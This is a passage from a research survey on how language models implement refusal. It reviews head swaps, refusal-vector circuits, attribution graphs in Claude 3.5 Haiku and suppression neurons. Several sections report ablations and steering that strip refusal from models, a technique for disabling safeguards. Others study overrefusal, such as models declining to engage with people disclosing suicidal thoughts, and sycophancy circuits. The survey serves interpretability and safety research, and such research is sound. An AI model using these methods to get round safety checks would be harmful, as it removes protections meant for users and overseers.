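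The third test is an interchange on the ten heads that did best in the second. Let $\ell(p)$ be the average negative log-likelihood per token of the same answer after prompt $p$, so a higher value means a less likely answer. For a sensitive prompt $s$, its control $c$ and a head $h$,

$$G = \ell(s) - \ell(c), \qquad N_h = \ell(s) - \ell(s;\, h \leftarrow c), \qquad S_h = \ell(c;\, h \leftarrow s) - \ell(c).$$

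Frank averages each quantity over the pairs and calls $N_h/G$ the head's *necessity* and $S_h/G$ its *sufficiency*. The gate candidate had the strongest combination of the two among the ten heads, but Frank did not swap the other 1,142, so a better candidate may exist.

The last test, *knockout*, sets the gate candidate's output to zero and measures the direct contributions of selected later heads. Frank ran all four tests in three models, and the table gives the results on 120 pairs for each model. A later head's contribution counts as falling or rising only if the 95 percent confidence interval for the change excludes zero.

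| Model | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads that fell | Later heads that rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 | 1 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 | 1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 | 1 |

Most of the later heads therefore depend somewhat on the gate candidate, but removing other heads has a similar, weaker effect. In a control on 20 pairs, knocking out the Qwen candidate suppressed the later heads by 10.5 percent on average, compared with 3.9 percent for ten random heads at similar depths and 7.7 percent for the most disruptive of those.

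The heads whose contributions rose without the gate are a problem for the proposed order of events. In Phi-4-mini, the only such head is the one Frank elsewhere calls the top amplifier. If it mainly amplified the gate's signal, its contribution should have fallen. It may have been compensating for the loss of the gate, as later heads do in self-repair, in which case it does more than amplify.

### What the swaps measure

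The interchange score does not isolate refusal, because an answer about the Berlin Wall is unlikely after a question about Tiananmen Square whether or not the model is inclined to refuse. A head that only carried the name of the event would therefore appear both necessary and sufficient. On sensitive prompts, the gate candidate attends mainly to the sensitive word, which is consistent with either gating refusal or carrying the event's name.

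This matters most in Qwen3-8B, which rarely refuses these political questions. Automated judges counted nine refusals among the 120 sensitive prompts, eight of them about Tiananmen Square. Two people who labelled the answers from a separate run counted 22 and 44, which suggests that refusals are hard to distinguish from evasions. To separate the two roles, one could replace the head's value on a refused question with its value on a refused question about another topic. If the head is a gate, the model should still refuse.

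The swaps also do not test a full causal model. The gate model described earlier predicts a response for every combination of base and source, but Frank's test requires only that the score move in the expected direction by more than chance.

### From internal scores to answers

Frank also tested whether ablating heads in Phi-4-mini changes its answers to harmful requests. Two people labelled 198 answers, 33 for each condition, without knowing which heads Frank had ablated. They agreed on 194.

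| Heads ablated | Refusals out of 33 |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| The gate candidate | 32 |
| Five heads in the gate's layer | 30 |
| Seven heads in one later layer | 30 |
| Ten heads across several layers | 8 |
| A mixed group of 26 heads across layers | 14 |

Ablating the gate candidate had no clear effect, but there were so few answers that the confidence interval includes a fall of up to 15 percentage points. Ablating ten heads across layers had a very large effect. Ablating the group of 26 had a smaller effect than ablating the group of ten, so the number of ablated heads cannot fully explain the results. But the experiment did not include a comparison with ten random heads spread over the same layers, and a yes-or-no label does not show whether the other 25 answers were useful replies or nonsense.

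In Gemma-2-2B, ablating all the selected groups of heads together reduced refusals only from 30 out of 30 to 29, although knockout had suppressed two of the three later heads. An effect on internal scores is therefore not enough to predict an effect on answers. In Phi-4-mini, Frank found a correlation of 0.43 between refusal and an internal measure of sensitive content when pooling the interventions, but −0.09 after removing the average differences between them. The measure did not predict which prompts' answers would change.

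### How small can a gate be?

In the gate model, setting $G$ determines whether the language model refuses. Frank's definition requires only that a gate influence what later components do. A head with 1 percent necessity can meet that definition, but so could many other heads.

Redundancy or self-repair could make the figure understate the head's importance. The choice of prompts could have the same effect. If most of the gap between the prompts comes from their different topics, 1 percent of the whole gap may be a larger share of the part that concerns refusal. The experiments do not show whether either explanation applies.

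*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a larger effect in another model, OLMo-3, but makes a more cautious claim about it. The leading head accounted for 11.7 percent of the effect measured by interchange, but did not carry the decision. The top ten heads accounted for 45 percent, and it took 67 to reach 80 percent. The measures differ, so these percentages are not directly comparable with Frank's, but both studies suggest that many heads contribute unequally to refusal.

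The OLMo-3 study also tested what information the heads pass on. Swapping only the harm-related part of the model's moral representations affected refusal nearly as much as swapping the full representations. This brings the claim closer to an implementation claim, because it now specifies the variable the heads are supposed to carry, but it would still need a rule for how harm combines with context.

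Frank found that the candidate gate's measured effect is weaker on inputs in an unfamiliar form, so it may not play the same role on all inputs as it does on ordinary prompts.

### Before and after the refusal vector

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu started from the refusal direction instead of searching for a gate. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they took the unit vector $v$ along the difference in means at layer 15 and defined the model's *refusal coordinate* as

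$$z = v^\top h,$$

where $h$ is the state of the residual stream. They then searched for two circuits. The *reconstruction circuit* comes before the vector and restores the coordinate after an experimenter has projected the direction out at every layer. The *transmission circuit* comes after the vector and carries the effect of steering to the generated words. They repeated the search for sycophancy, using one vector from the end of the prompt and another averaged over the response.

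This table gives $F$, the share of the effect that each circuit recovers alone, and $N$, the share that disappears without it.

| Circuit | Connections | Share of candidates | $F$ | $N$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, reconstruction | 699 | 0.27% | 98.8% | 93.9% |
| Refusal, transmission | 8,000 | 4.12% | 87.1% | 99.7% |
| Sycophancy, reconstruction (prompt vector) | 16,451 | 6.30% | 101.3% | 87.4% |
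| Sycophancy, reconstruction (response vector) | 14,656 | 3.11% | 77.1% | 69.7% |
| Sycophancy, transmission (response vector) | 2,998 | 4.27% | 91.6% | 99.7% |

The transmission circuit for refusal also carried most of steering's effect when the model wrote full answers. Steering away from refusal lowered the refusal rate on 64 harmful prompts from 98.4 to 3.1 percent. The rate was 9.4 percent when steering could act only through the circuit, and it returned to 98.4 percent when steering could act through everything except the circuit. A random circuit of matched size transmitted no detectable effect.

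Like Cheng and colleagues' circuits, this one explains the effect of steering. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu do not claim that the unsteered model refuses through the same connections. One could test this directly by keeping the transmission circuit fixed and checking whether it also carries the difference between a harmful request and a harmless one.

For sycophancy, a small circuit transmitted steering along the response vector, but even 14,656 connections could not reconstruct that vector to the 85 percent standard. Researchers who looked only at transmission would have concluded that sycophancy has a compact mechanism.

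### Restoring one coordinate

To test whether the refusal coordinate itself matters, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu ablated the 3,000 highest-ranked connections before layer 15. These are a different set from the 699 and need not form complete paths. The average log-odds of refusing fell from 4.94 to −9.73, while ablating random sets of the same size left them between 4.55 and 4.70. The researchers then restored only the refusal coordinate at layer 15, leaving the rest of the state damaged. This raised the log-odds to 4.10, recovering 94.2 percent of the loss.

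One number per token therefore carried nearly everything that the ablation had removed. This is informative because ablating 3,000 connections could have affected refusal through many other dimensions. But the values inserted during the ablation came from a run without the refusal direction, so the ablation targeted that direction from the start. The researchers limit the claim to this ablation and to a score at the end of the prompt, and say that it doesn't show that all natural refusal is one-dimensional.

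The coordinate's share also depends on whether an experimenter restores it or removes it. Removing it at layer 15 from an otherwise undamaged model lowered the log-odds by 9.0 points, only 61 percent of the 14.7 points lost to the ablation. (The ablation may have left the coordinate at a value other than zero, which could explain part of the difference.)

For sycophancy, the researchers used a more natural test, swapping parts of the state between a run with an instruction to be sycophantic and a run with the opposite instruction. Swapping the coordinate removed 29.7 percent of the shift in preference, swapping everything perpendicular to it removed 48.5 percent, and swapping the whole state removed 80.8 percent. Refusal may be much closer to one-dimensional than sycophancy, but comparing this 30 percent with the 94 percent for refusal doesn't establish that, because the two figures come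 from different experiments. The comparable test for refusal is the swap between ordinary prompts proposed earlier.

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu also joined a circuit before layer 15 to one after it. The combined circuit had 10,699 connections and an $F$ of 85.6 percent, while a direct search from input to output needed 21,605 connections to form a connected circuit with a similar score. Layer 15 is thus a convenient place to divide the computation. But the join passes on the whole state at that layer, so the result is not evidence that everything goes through the coordinate.

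### Refusal written late

A signal halfway through the model may be far from the step that produces the words of a refusal. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and major Indian languages. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many specialised feed-forward blocks (experts).

They found that the model represents harm in much the same way in every language they tested. At layer 11 of 19, the harm directions for English and the Indian languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.90. But the change in the model's state that accompanied refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer, and was by far largest in the last layers. Zhao and colleagues had separated harmfulness from refusal, and this result extends that separation to a multilingual model.

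Adding the harm direction once, at layer 10 of Sarvam-30B, made refusal words more likely at that layer, but the effect had vanished by the output. Adding it at every generated token made the model refuse 65 percent of the harmful requests it had previously answered, compared with about 13 percent for a random vector of the same size. Kompella and Mahajan conclude that refusal develops during generation. Sarvam-30B writes a chain of thought before it answers, and they accept that this conclusion may not hold for models that answer immediately.

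They trace the late change to the last layer, where the experts push towards refusal and attention pushes against it. Halving the attention output made the model refuse 54 percent of the harmful requests it had answered, with little loss of fluency. Reducing it to a quarter made the model refuse only 37 percent, and fluency fell sharply. If attention only suppressed refusal, the larger reduction should have produced more refusals, so it probably damaged other processing too.

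This late stage may explain why the model refuses some requests in English but answers them in other languages. The experts most associated with harm overlapped substantially between English and the Indian languages in the middle of the model, but hardly at all in the last layer. This evidence is correlational, and Kompella and Mahajan call the explanation a candidate mechanism. A second mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, showed a similar opposition between experts and attention. That model did not write a chain of thought, so its results are not evidence for or against the claim about generation.

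The choice of experiment may also determine whether researchers find attention heads or feed-forward blocks. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) reports that feed-forward blocks wrote towards the refusal direction on both harmful and harmless prompts, while several attention heads did so mainly on harmful ones. Swapping activations between the two kinds of prompt would identify the heads but largely miss the blocks' constant contribution, which zero ablation would remove.

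### Circuits that change with training

The same base model can also acquire different refusal circuits. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways: to imitate example answers, to imitate answers that first reason about safety, and to prefer one answer over another. It then swapped activations between harmful and harmless prompts.

In Llama, imitation training produced a circuit in which one attention head had the largest effect, and that head worked against refusal. After training with reasoning, a feed-forward block in the last layer had the largest effect, and it favoured refusal. Preference training spread the effect over several feed-forward blocks. In Qwen, feed-forward blocks had the largest effects under all three methods, so the circuit depends on the model's design as well as the training method.

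Like Labunets's experiment on the wording of refusals, this study treats a feature of training as a variable, but it is uncertain how much it adds to the explanation. Resampling the prompts changed the ranking of components considerably in some models. In Gemma, the average rank correlation was 0.93 after training with reasoning but only 0.39 after preference training. The researchers used the same random seed throughout, so they could not measure how much circuits differ between runs of the same training method. Preference training also used fewer prompts, which could also explain the differences.

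### One circuit for every kind of harm?

Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, compared refusal circuits for crime, hate, health, legal and sexual content in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each category, they selected the 20 percent of feed-forward output channels that best distinguished refusing from complying. They measured overlap by the *Jaccard index*, the number of channels in both sets divided by the number in either. The average was 0.571, so two categories shared about 73 percent of their channels. Two random sets of this size would have an index of about 0.11.

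Kasliwal and colleagues infer that refusal relies on a largely shared network, but their method makes some overlap likely. Each comparison used the same harmful request twice, followed once by a refusing phrase and once by a complying phrase, and the phrases came from shared lists. The selected channels may therefore respond to the wording of refusals as well as to the reasons for them.

Kasliwal and colleagues also trained the model to refuse by changing only the selected channels, and compared this with changing only the lowest-ranked ones. The selected channels worked better by an average of 20 percentage points, but changing the lowest-ranked channels still raised the refusal rate for sexual content from 8 to 46 percent. The ranking therefore carries causal information, but training can produce refusal through other channels too. The results come from a single random seed, and the researchers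 say that the method does not give a complete causal account.

A narrower selection gives a different result. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) kept only the top 1 percent of weight rows in Qwen3 and found two clusters, one for hate and crime and another for medical and legal requests. The overlap between clusters was at most 0.13, which is still far above chance. A broad set may include weights used for refusal in general that a narrow set leaves out. That would be consistent with *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, which found a common core of features across different kinds of refusal.

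The same audit of weight rows found that two selection methods chose sets that overlapped by only 3 to 6 percent, yet editing either set made the model refuse. Neither set can be the only one that controls refusal, so a claim about overlap between categories also depends on the method used to select the components.

Overlap alone does not show whether different detectors feed one shared refusal mechanism. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals due to missing knowledge. In three models, ablating five attention heads weakened a signal common to both kinds more than ablating random heads did, though the researchers say this does not establish a complete circuit. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) gives evidence that Gemma-2-9B-IT has separate circuits for refusing harmful content and for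 deflecting questions about itself. Ablating the features for one kind of refusal was most selective at layer 20, but at layer 31 ablating the harmful-content features also affected the deflections. Two circuits that are separate in the middle of a model could still share components near the output.

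## What do attribution graphs show about refusal in the original model?

A circuit made of attention heads and feed-forward channels does not specify what information passes between its parts. An *attribution graph* describes a model's computation on one prompt in terms of learned features, which people can often interpret, and shows how much each feature contributes to later features and to the next token. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used these graphs in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chat model from Anthropic, refuses harmful requests and declines questions it cannot answer. But the graphs describe a *replacement model*, in which the features replace Haiku's feed-forward layers, so a conclusion about Haiku itself requires an experiment on Haiku.

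### Building the graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out the method, which starts with a *transcoder*. Like a sparse autoencoder, this is a separate network with only a few features active at a time, but it learns to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda had already used transcoders to analyse circuits. Ameisen and colleagues use a *cross-layer* transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer and every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the features there have activations

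$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell),$$

where JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. The transcoder's estimate of the feed-forward output $y^\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

Training reduces the sum of the squared error between $\hat{y}^\ell$ and $y^\ell$ and a penalty that grows with the number and strength of active features. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features.

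Next, researchers substitute the features for the feed-forward layers and run the model. The substitution loses whatever the transcoder failed to learn, and the losses compound, because each layer's features now receive slightly wrong inputs from the layers before. In an 18-layer test model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50 percent of prompts. (These were prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, so the test left out easy tokens.)

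To study a particular prompt, researchers then add an error term $y^\ell - \hat{y}^\ell$ at every layer and token. The result, the *local* replacement model, reproduces all of the original's activations and outputs on that prompt. The error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the features are right. The graph also doesn't explain the error terms, which can influence later features but have no inputs in the graph.

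The next step freezes every attention pattern and the scaling factors in layer normalisation at the values they had on that prompt. This makes the input to each feature a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. The graph includes the information that heads copy from one token to another, but not why the heads attended where they did. That may be a serious omission for refusal, since Arditi and colleagues found that the refusal signal in Qwen 1.8B depends on where certain heads attend.

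Finally, the method traces influence from the tokens of the prompt to a chosen output token. The strength of the connection from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the linear routes between them. These strengths divide up a feature's input, but they don't directly give the effect of removing a connection. If a feature has a threshold of 3 and receives 2 from each of two sources, each source supplies half of the input, yet removing either one silences the feature completely.

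Full graphs can have millions of connections, so researchers prune them. Pruning typically removes about 90 percent of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 percent. Hundreds of nodes remain, and researchers group related features by hand, which is partly a matter of judgement. Lindsey and colleagues say they gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are successful cases.

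### Two wirings with the same outputs

An attribution graph can misrepresent the original model even when the transcoder makes no errors. Suppose a network refuses in two steps. Its first feed-forward layer writes $g$, which is 1 when the gate is on and 0 otherwise. The second layer reads $g$ and writes a refusal score $r = g$. A transcoder could copy this with one feature in each layer. It could also use a single feature in the first layer that writes $g$ to that layer's output and $r$ directly to the second layer's output. Both versions reproduce every output on every prompt.

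Training favours the version with one feature because its penalty is lower. For each active feature, Ameisen and colleagues' penalty adds an amount proportional to $\tanh(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec}} \rVert\, a)$, where $a$ is the feature's activation and $\lVert W_{\text{dec}} \rVert$ is the norm of all the vectors it writes, concatenated. If $c = 1$, every activation is 1 and every written vector has length 1, the $\tanh$ terms total $2\tanh(1) \approx 1.52$ for two features and $\tanh(\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.89$ for the single feature.

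The two versions give different predictions for what would happen if an experimenter set $g$ to zero after the first layer. The real network would stop refusing, because its second layer takes $g$ as input. The graph with one feature has no connection from $g$ to $r$, so it predicts that refusal would continue. Inhibiting the single feature's output at both layers would not reveal the mistake, since refusal would stop under either wiring. To reveal it, an intervention in the original model has to target the connection from $g$ to $r$.

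Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that an indirect effect in a graph may not exist in the original model. They usually test a group of features by multiplying its activity by a negative number and inserting the altered output into the original model over a range of layers. Within that range, they hold other activity at its altered values, so direct effects there are bound to match the graph and the match is not evidence for it. They regard changes in the model's answer as the most important check. The interventions in *Circuit Tracing* also kept attention patterns fixed, so they could not reveal effects that work by changing where heads attend.

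### What a fidelity score supports

*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) releases software for training cross-layer transcoders and applies it to GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. It reports approximate values for three measures of fidelity. The last two follow definitions from *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026).

| Measure | Value | What it measures |
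|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.7–0.8 | Share of the variation in feed-forward outputs that the transcoder reproduces |
| Completeness | 0.95 | Share of the input to the graph's nodes that comes from features and not error terms, giving more weight to nodes that matter more for the output |
| Replacement score | 0.8 | Share of the influence from prompt to output that passes through features and not error terms |

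Completeness is higher than the replacement score because it measures each step separately, while the replacement score measures whole paths from prompt to output, which have several steps. If 95 percent of the influence at each step comes from features, the share that passes through four steps without going through an error term is $0.95^4$, or 81 percent. Raising the one-step figure to 97 percent would raise the four-step figure to 89 percent, so path measures depend heavily on reconstruction at each layer.

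A replacement score of 0.8 means that researchers can follow most of the influence *in the graph* through features they can inspect, not that the graph is 80 percent correct about the original model. The transcoder with the wrong wiring would score 1 on all three measures. The scores also exclude anything that works by changing attention patterns, because the method freezes those patterns before computing influence.

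Explained variance is an even weaker measure of how well a transcoder captures a particular behaviour. If activity related to refusal made up 1 percent of the variation in a layer's output, a transcoder could miss all of it and still explain 80 percent of the total. This could well happen with transcoders trained on ordinary text. Draye and colleagues trained theirs for Llama on web pages, and Lindsey and colleagues found very few refusal features when they trained on pretraining data alone. A study of refusal should therefore report fidelity on harmful requests in chat format and the share of influence on the refusal token that comes from error terms.

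Birardi and Paulo compared two groupings of features in a graph of Gemma-2-2B completing "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Their automatic grouping had a replacement score of 0.53, and a human-made one had a score of 0.30. These scores are lower than Draye and colleagues' figure because they count only influence through the grouped features. In the original model, Birardi and Paulo then used each grouping to suppress the features for another state and amplify those for Dallas, Texas and Austin, to see whether the model would answer "Austin". This worked for 40 of 49 states with the automatic grouping and 38 of 49 with the human one, so the two groupings worked almost equally well despite the large difference in their scores.

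The same study also tested the effect of swapping features, which is better evidence than a fidelity score. Across all pairs of states, swapping the labelled features redirected the answer in 72.8 percent of cases, compared with 0.7 percent for random features matched for number and layer and 4.2 percent for the most influential features regardless of label. Attention was free to change during these tests. However, the success rate was only 18.9 percent on questions about who painted a picture. The researchers tried several combinations of features and many strengths for each pair and counted the best result. They did the same for the controls, so the comparison is fair, but the success rates do not describe what happens at normal strengths.

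### Harmful requests in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues' main example of refusal is a request for an advertisement about cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Haiku will write an advertisement for either product alone. Mixing them produces a toxic gas, so recognising the harm requires an inference. Haiku usually begins a refusal with "I apologize", and the researchers used "I" as a proxy for the initial decision to refuse and traced influence back from it. Intervening on the main groups of features in the original model could bypass the refusal, which supports a control claim about this prompt.

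To test a mediation claim, one could set the features for harmful requests to the values they take on the combined request while Haiku answers the request about bleach alone. If those features carry the effect, Haiku should now refuse. Lindsey and colleagues ran a similar test on the capital of Texas. When they suppressed the features for Texas and activated features from a prompt about California, Haiku answered "Sacramento". However, they chose the strength of the added features, and other replacements needed greater strengths, so this was not quite an interchange intervention.

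Lindsey and colleagues used the weights that connect features in the transcoder to look beyond one prompt. They started from a general feature for harmful requests and found that its inputs often came from features for particular kinds of harm, most of which were active in ordinary text as well as chats. Its outputs led to refusal features in later layers. On 200 varied harmful prompts, several dozen features were consistently influential, and they fell into loose groups. Lindsey and colleagues infer that refusal is more complicated than a single yes-or-no classifier along one direction, which is consistent with Wollschläger and colleagues' cones.

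These connections are weaker evidence than an intervention. Millions of features share the residual stream, so many have large weights between them even though they are never active together. To remove such connections, Ameisen and colleagues multiply the weight $V_{ij}$ from feature $i$ to feature $j$ by a measure of how often the two are active together:

$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}.$$

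They found that some connections with tiny weights then rank highly just because the features occur together. The measure also underestimates inhibitory connections, because a feature that reliably suppresses another is rarely active at the same time as it.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a model learns about separate harms in pretraining, and that fine-tuning then connects them to general features for harmful requests. Dictionaries trained on pretraining data contain few refusal features, which fits this idea. But such data also contains few refusals, so a dictionary might not learn features for them even if the model had them. Labunets's finding that OLMo-2 1B had no working refusal direction before instruction training is more direct support, because it came from testing the model at different stages.

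### Declining to answer by default

Haiku also declines questions when it lacks the answer. Asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, it replies that it can find no record of him. In the graph, this reply comes from a group of "can't answer" features, which receive input from features active on chat prompts in general and from features for unfamiliar names. In the graph for the same question about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers inhibit the "can't answer" features. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku declines by default and answers when recognition suppresses that default.

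They tested this in the original model, using questions about sports and about academic papers:

| Question about | Normal response | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin (unknown) | Declines | Activate "known answer" features | Names a seemingly random sport |
| Michael Jordan | "Basketball" | Inhibit "known answer" features | Sometimes gives a word suggesting uncertainty |
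| Michael Jordan | "Basketball" | Activate "unknown name" features | Does not decline |
| Josh Batson, a less-known researcher | Declines | Activate "known answer" features | Invents a paper, more strongly as activation rises |
| Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher | Names a paper he did not write | Inhibit "known answer" features | Eventually declines |

The Karpathy case is the most informative because it begins with an error the model made without intervention. Several of the "known answer" features were weakly active on his name, though Haiku lacked the information to answer. Inhibiting them increased the activity of the "can't answer" features and finally produced a refusal. This links the error to a component that also changes the response in other cases.

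The failure with "unknown name" features surprised the researchers. Inhibition from the "known answer" features may have outweighed their effect, but the proposed circuit doesn't specify how strong each influence is, so it is compatible with either result. The interventions also needed strengths well above the features' normal activity, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism. The experiments support control claims about both groups of features, but not yet an implementation claim.

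### A different default in a smaller model

The default may differ between models. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B. It answered 235 correctly and 402 wrongly, and declined 147, all of which concerned events after the end of its training data. Kazei used probes and a sparse autoencoder, not attribution graphs. Of the autoencoder's 32,768 features, one was active on every refusal and corresponded to the word "As", which usually begins Qwen's refusals ("As of my knowledge cutoff"). No similar feature marked wrong answers. Kazei concludes that Qwen attempts an answer by default and that declining is the exception, the reverse of the account of Haiku.

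That conclusion depends partly on not finding a feature in a dictionary that explained only half of the variance in the activations and came from the base model, not the chat version. The questions also differ, since Haiku's graphs concern unfamiliar names, while Qwen seems to react to dates. But Qwen's behaviour gives the conclusion some support, because it attempted most questions it could not answer, whereas Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5 percent of the post-cutoff questions it failed to answer correctly. Kazei suggests that later training determines which default a model acquires. Researchers could compare the mechanisms directly by looking for features in Qwen that respond to known people, inhibiting them, and checking whether Qwen starts declining to answer.

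Kazei's interventions on Qwen also suggest a limit to tracing a refusal from its first token. Kazei took 30 questions that Qwen had answered wrongly and added a vector for refusal once, just before the answer began. When the vector was about 0.9 times as long as the model's own state, 97 percent of the answers opened like a refusal, but only 30 percent were refusals when judged in full, and the rest went on to give an answer. Forcing the opening word without changing any activation produced about the same share of refusals, so in Qwen the vector mostly controls the opening. The first token "I" may predict refusal much better in Haiku, but a graph traced from that token still explains only how the reply begins.

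The opposite push turned 77 percent of refusals into wrong answers, while 93 percent of correct answers stayed correct. The direction affects whether Qwen attempts an answer, but doesn't seem to affect the knowledge behind the answer. Random vectors and a vector fitted to shuffled labels had no such effect when the added vector was shorter than the state vector.

### Refusing people who disclose suicidal thoughts

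In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) used both graphs and interventions to study a case where refusal can itself do harm. Some models decline to engage with a person who discloses suicidal thoughts, as though the person had asked for something dangerous. The researchers fitted a refusal direction to ordinary harmful and harmless requests, excluding any about suicide or self-harm, and tested it on social-media posts.

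Removing the direction reduced explicit refusals in Phi-4-mini from 20–31 percent, depending on the set of posts, to less than 1 percent. Replies that failed to engage in any way fell less, from 35–40 percent to 10–19 percent. In Llama-3.1-8B, both kinds almost disappeared. Removing a random direction had much smaller effects. The direction therefore controls a kind of explicit refusal that was absent from the data used to find it, which is some evidence that it generalises. But the replies did not become safer. On Reddit posts, a judge model flagged 71.4 percent of Phi-4-mini's replies for problems such as inattention or inaccurate information, up from 44.7 percent.

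A second experiment comes closer to a test of mediation. Giving Phi-4-mini labels describing each Reddit post and a response protocol written with clinicians lowered the rate of refusal and non-engagement from 35.3 to 1.7 percent and moved the activations away from refusal. Applying the average shift along the refusal direction without the labels and protocol lowered the rate to 15.2 percent, about 60 percent of the full effect. Reversing the shift with the labels and protocol in place raised the rate to only 10.5 percent, about 26 percent of the effect. Random shifts of the same size did not reproduce this pattern in Phi-4-mini. In Llama-3.1-8B, they worked as well as the real shift, and reversing the real shift did not restore refusals, so the evidence for mediation is limited to Phi-4-mini. Even in that model, only 3.7 percent of replies were flagged after the reversal, so the protocol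 must improve replies in other ways too.

This study's attribution graphs are exploratory. They cover 20 inattentive replies from Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and a language model labelled the features. In Gemma, features for distress fed into features for hedging and negation. In Llama, features for suicide led to features for depression, and then to apology and the format of an online forum. In Qwen, features for crisis resources were active, but features for the form of a supportive letter shaped the reply. Goel and colleagues suggest that a model can recognise the risk and still respond badly because other features determine the form of the reply.

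The interventions on the refusal direction cannot confirm this, because they used different models and a vector that the graphs do not contain. Researchers could test the graph for Gemma by inhibiting its hedging features, with attention free to change, and comparing the replies with those after inhibiting random features from the same layers. If the graph is right, inhibiting the hedging features should make the replies engage more with what the person wrote, while the distress features stay as active as before.

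## Do suppression neurons and entropy neurons explain a model's output?

Suppression neurons and entropy neurons change token scores near the output, regardless of which features shaped the reply earlier. An attribution graph would miss most of an entropy neuron's effect, because the neuron acts by changing the scaling factor in layer normalisation, which the graph treats as fixed.

### Finding suppression neurons from their weights

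Multiplying a neuron's output vector $w_{\text{out}}$ by the unembedding matrix,

$$W_U\, w_{\text{out}},$$

gives the neuron's approximate direct effect on the score of every token, which for GPT-2 is a list of 50,257 numbers. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, classified neurons by the shape of this list. *Prediction neurons* raise the scores of a related set of tokens and leave most others nearly unchanged. Suppression neurons lower the scores of such a set, for example the tokens that contain an open parenthesis. *Partition neurons* split the vocabulary in two, raising one part and lowering the other.

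Two statistics tell these types apart. *Kurtosis* is high when a few extreme values account for most of the variation, and *skew* shows on which side those values lie. Suppose a neuron lowers the scores of a fraction $p$ of all tokens by the same amount and leaves the rest alone. Then

$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 3, \qquad \text{skew} = -\frac{1-2p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

If the neuron affects 1 percent of tokens, the kurtosis is 98 and the skew is about −9.8. A prediction neuron for the same tokens has a skew of +9.8. A neuron that affects half the vocabulary has a kurtosis of 1 and no skew. Gurnee and colleagues included only neurons with a kurtosis above 10 when they compared skews in the last four layers. In this simplified case, that threshold excludes any neuron that suppresses more than about 8 percent of the vocabulary.

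They calculated these statistics for five medium-sized GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. From about halfway through each model, prediction neurons became more common with depth, until a sudden shift towards suppression neurons at the very end. The pattern was very similar in all five models. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to represent input tokens and to score output tokens, which could have produced the pattern. To check this, they also tested five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, which use separate matrices, and found largely the same pattern.

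Whether individual neurons recur is a separate question. Gurnee and colleagues recorded activity on 100 million tokens and looked for each neuron's best match in the other models. If $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation between neuron $i$ and neuron $j$ of another model $m$, and $\bar\rho_{ij}$ is the same quantity after a random rotation of that model's neurons, the excess correlation is

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{m \in M} \Big( \max_{j} \rho_{ij} - \max_{j} \bar\rho_{ij} \Big),$$

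where $M$ is the set of other models. They called a neuron universal if this exceeded 0.5, a threshold they chose without a principled reason. About 1.2 percent of neurons passed in the medium GPT-2 and 4.2 percent in the small one. Nearly all the universal neurons in later layers were prediction, suppression or partition neurons, but the researchers give no separate count for suppression neurons. The late shift towards suppression therefore recurs reliably, but it is unclear how many individual suppression neurons do.

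These neurons also show why recorded activity is a poor guide to causal effect. A neuron that suppresses years is active far more often when the next token is a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that it responds when a year is plausible but uncertain, which would explain why its activity correlates with years even though it lowers the probability the model assigns to them.

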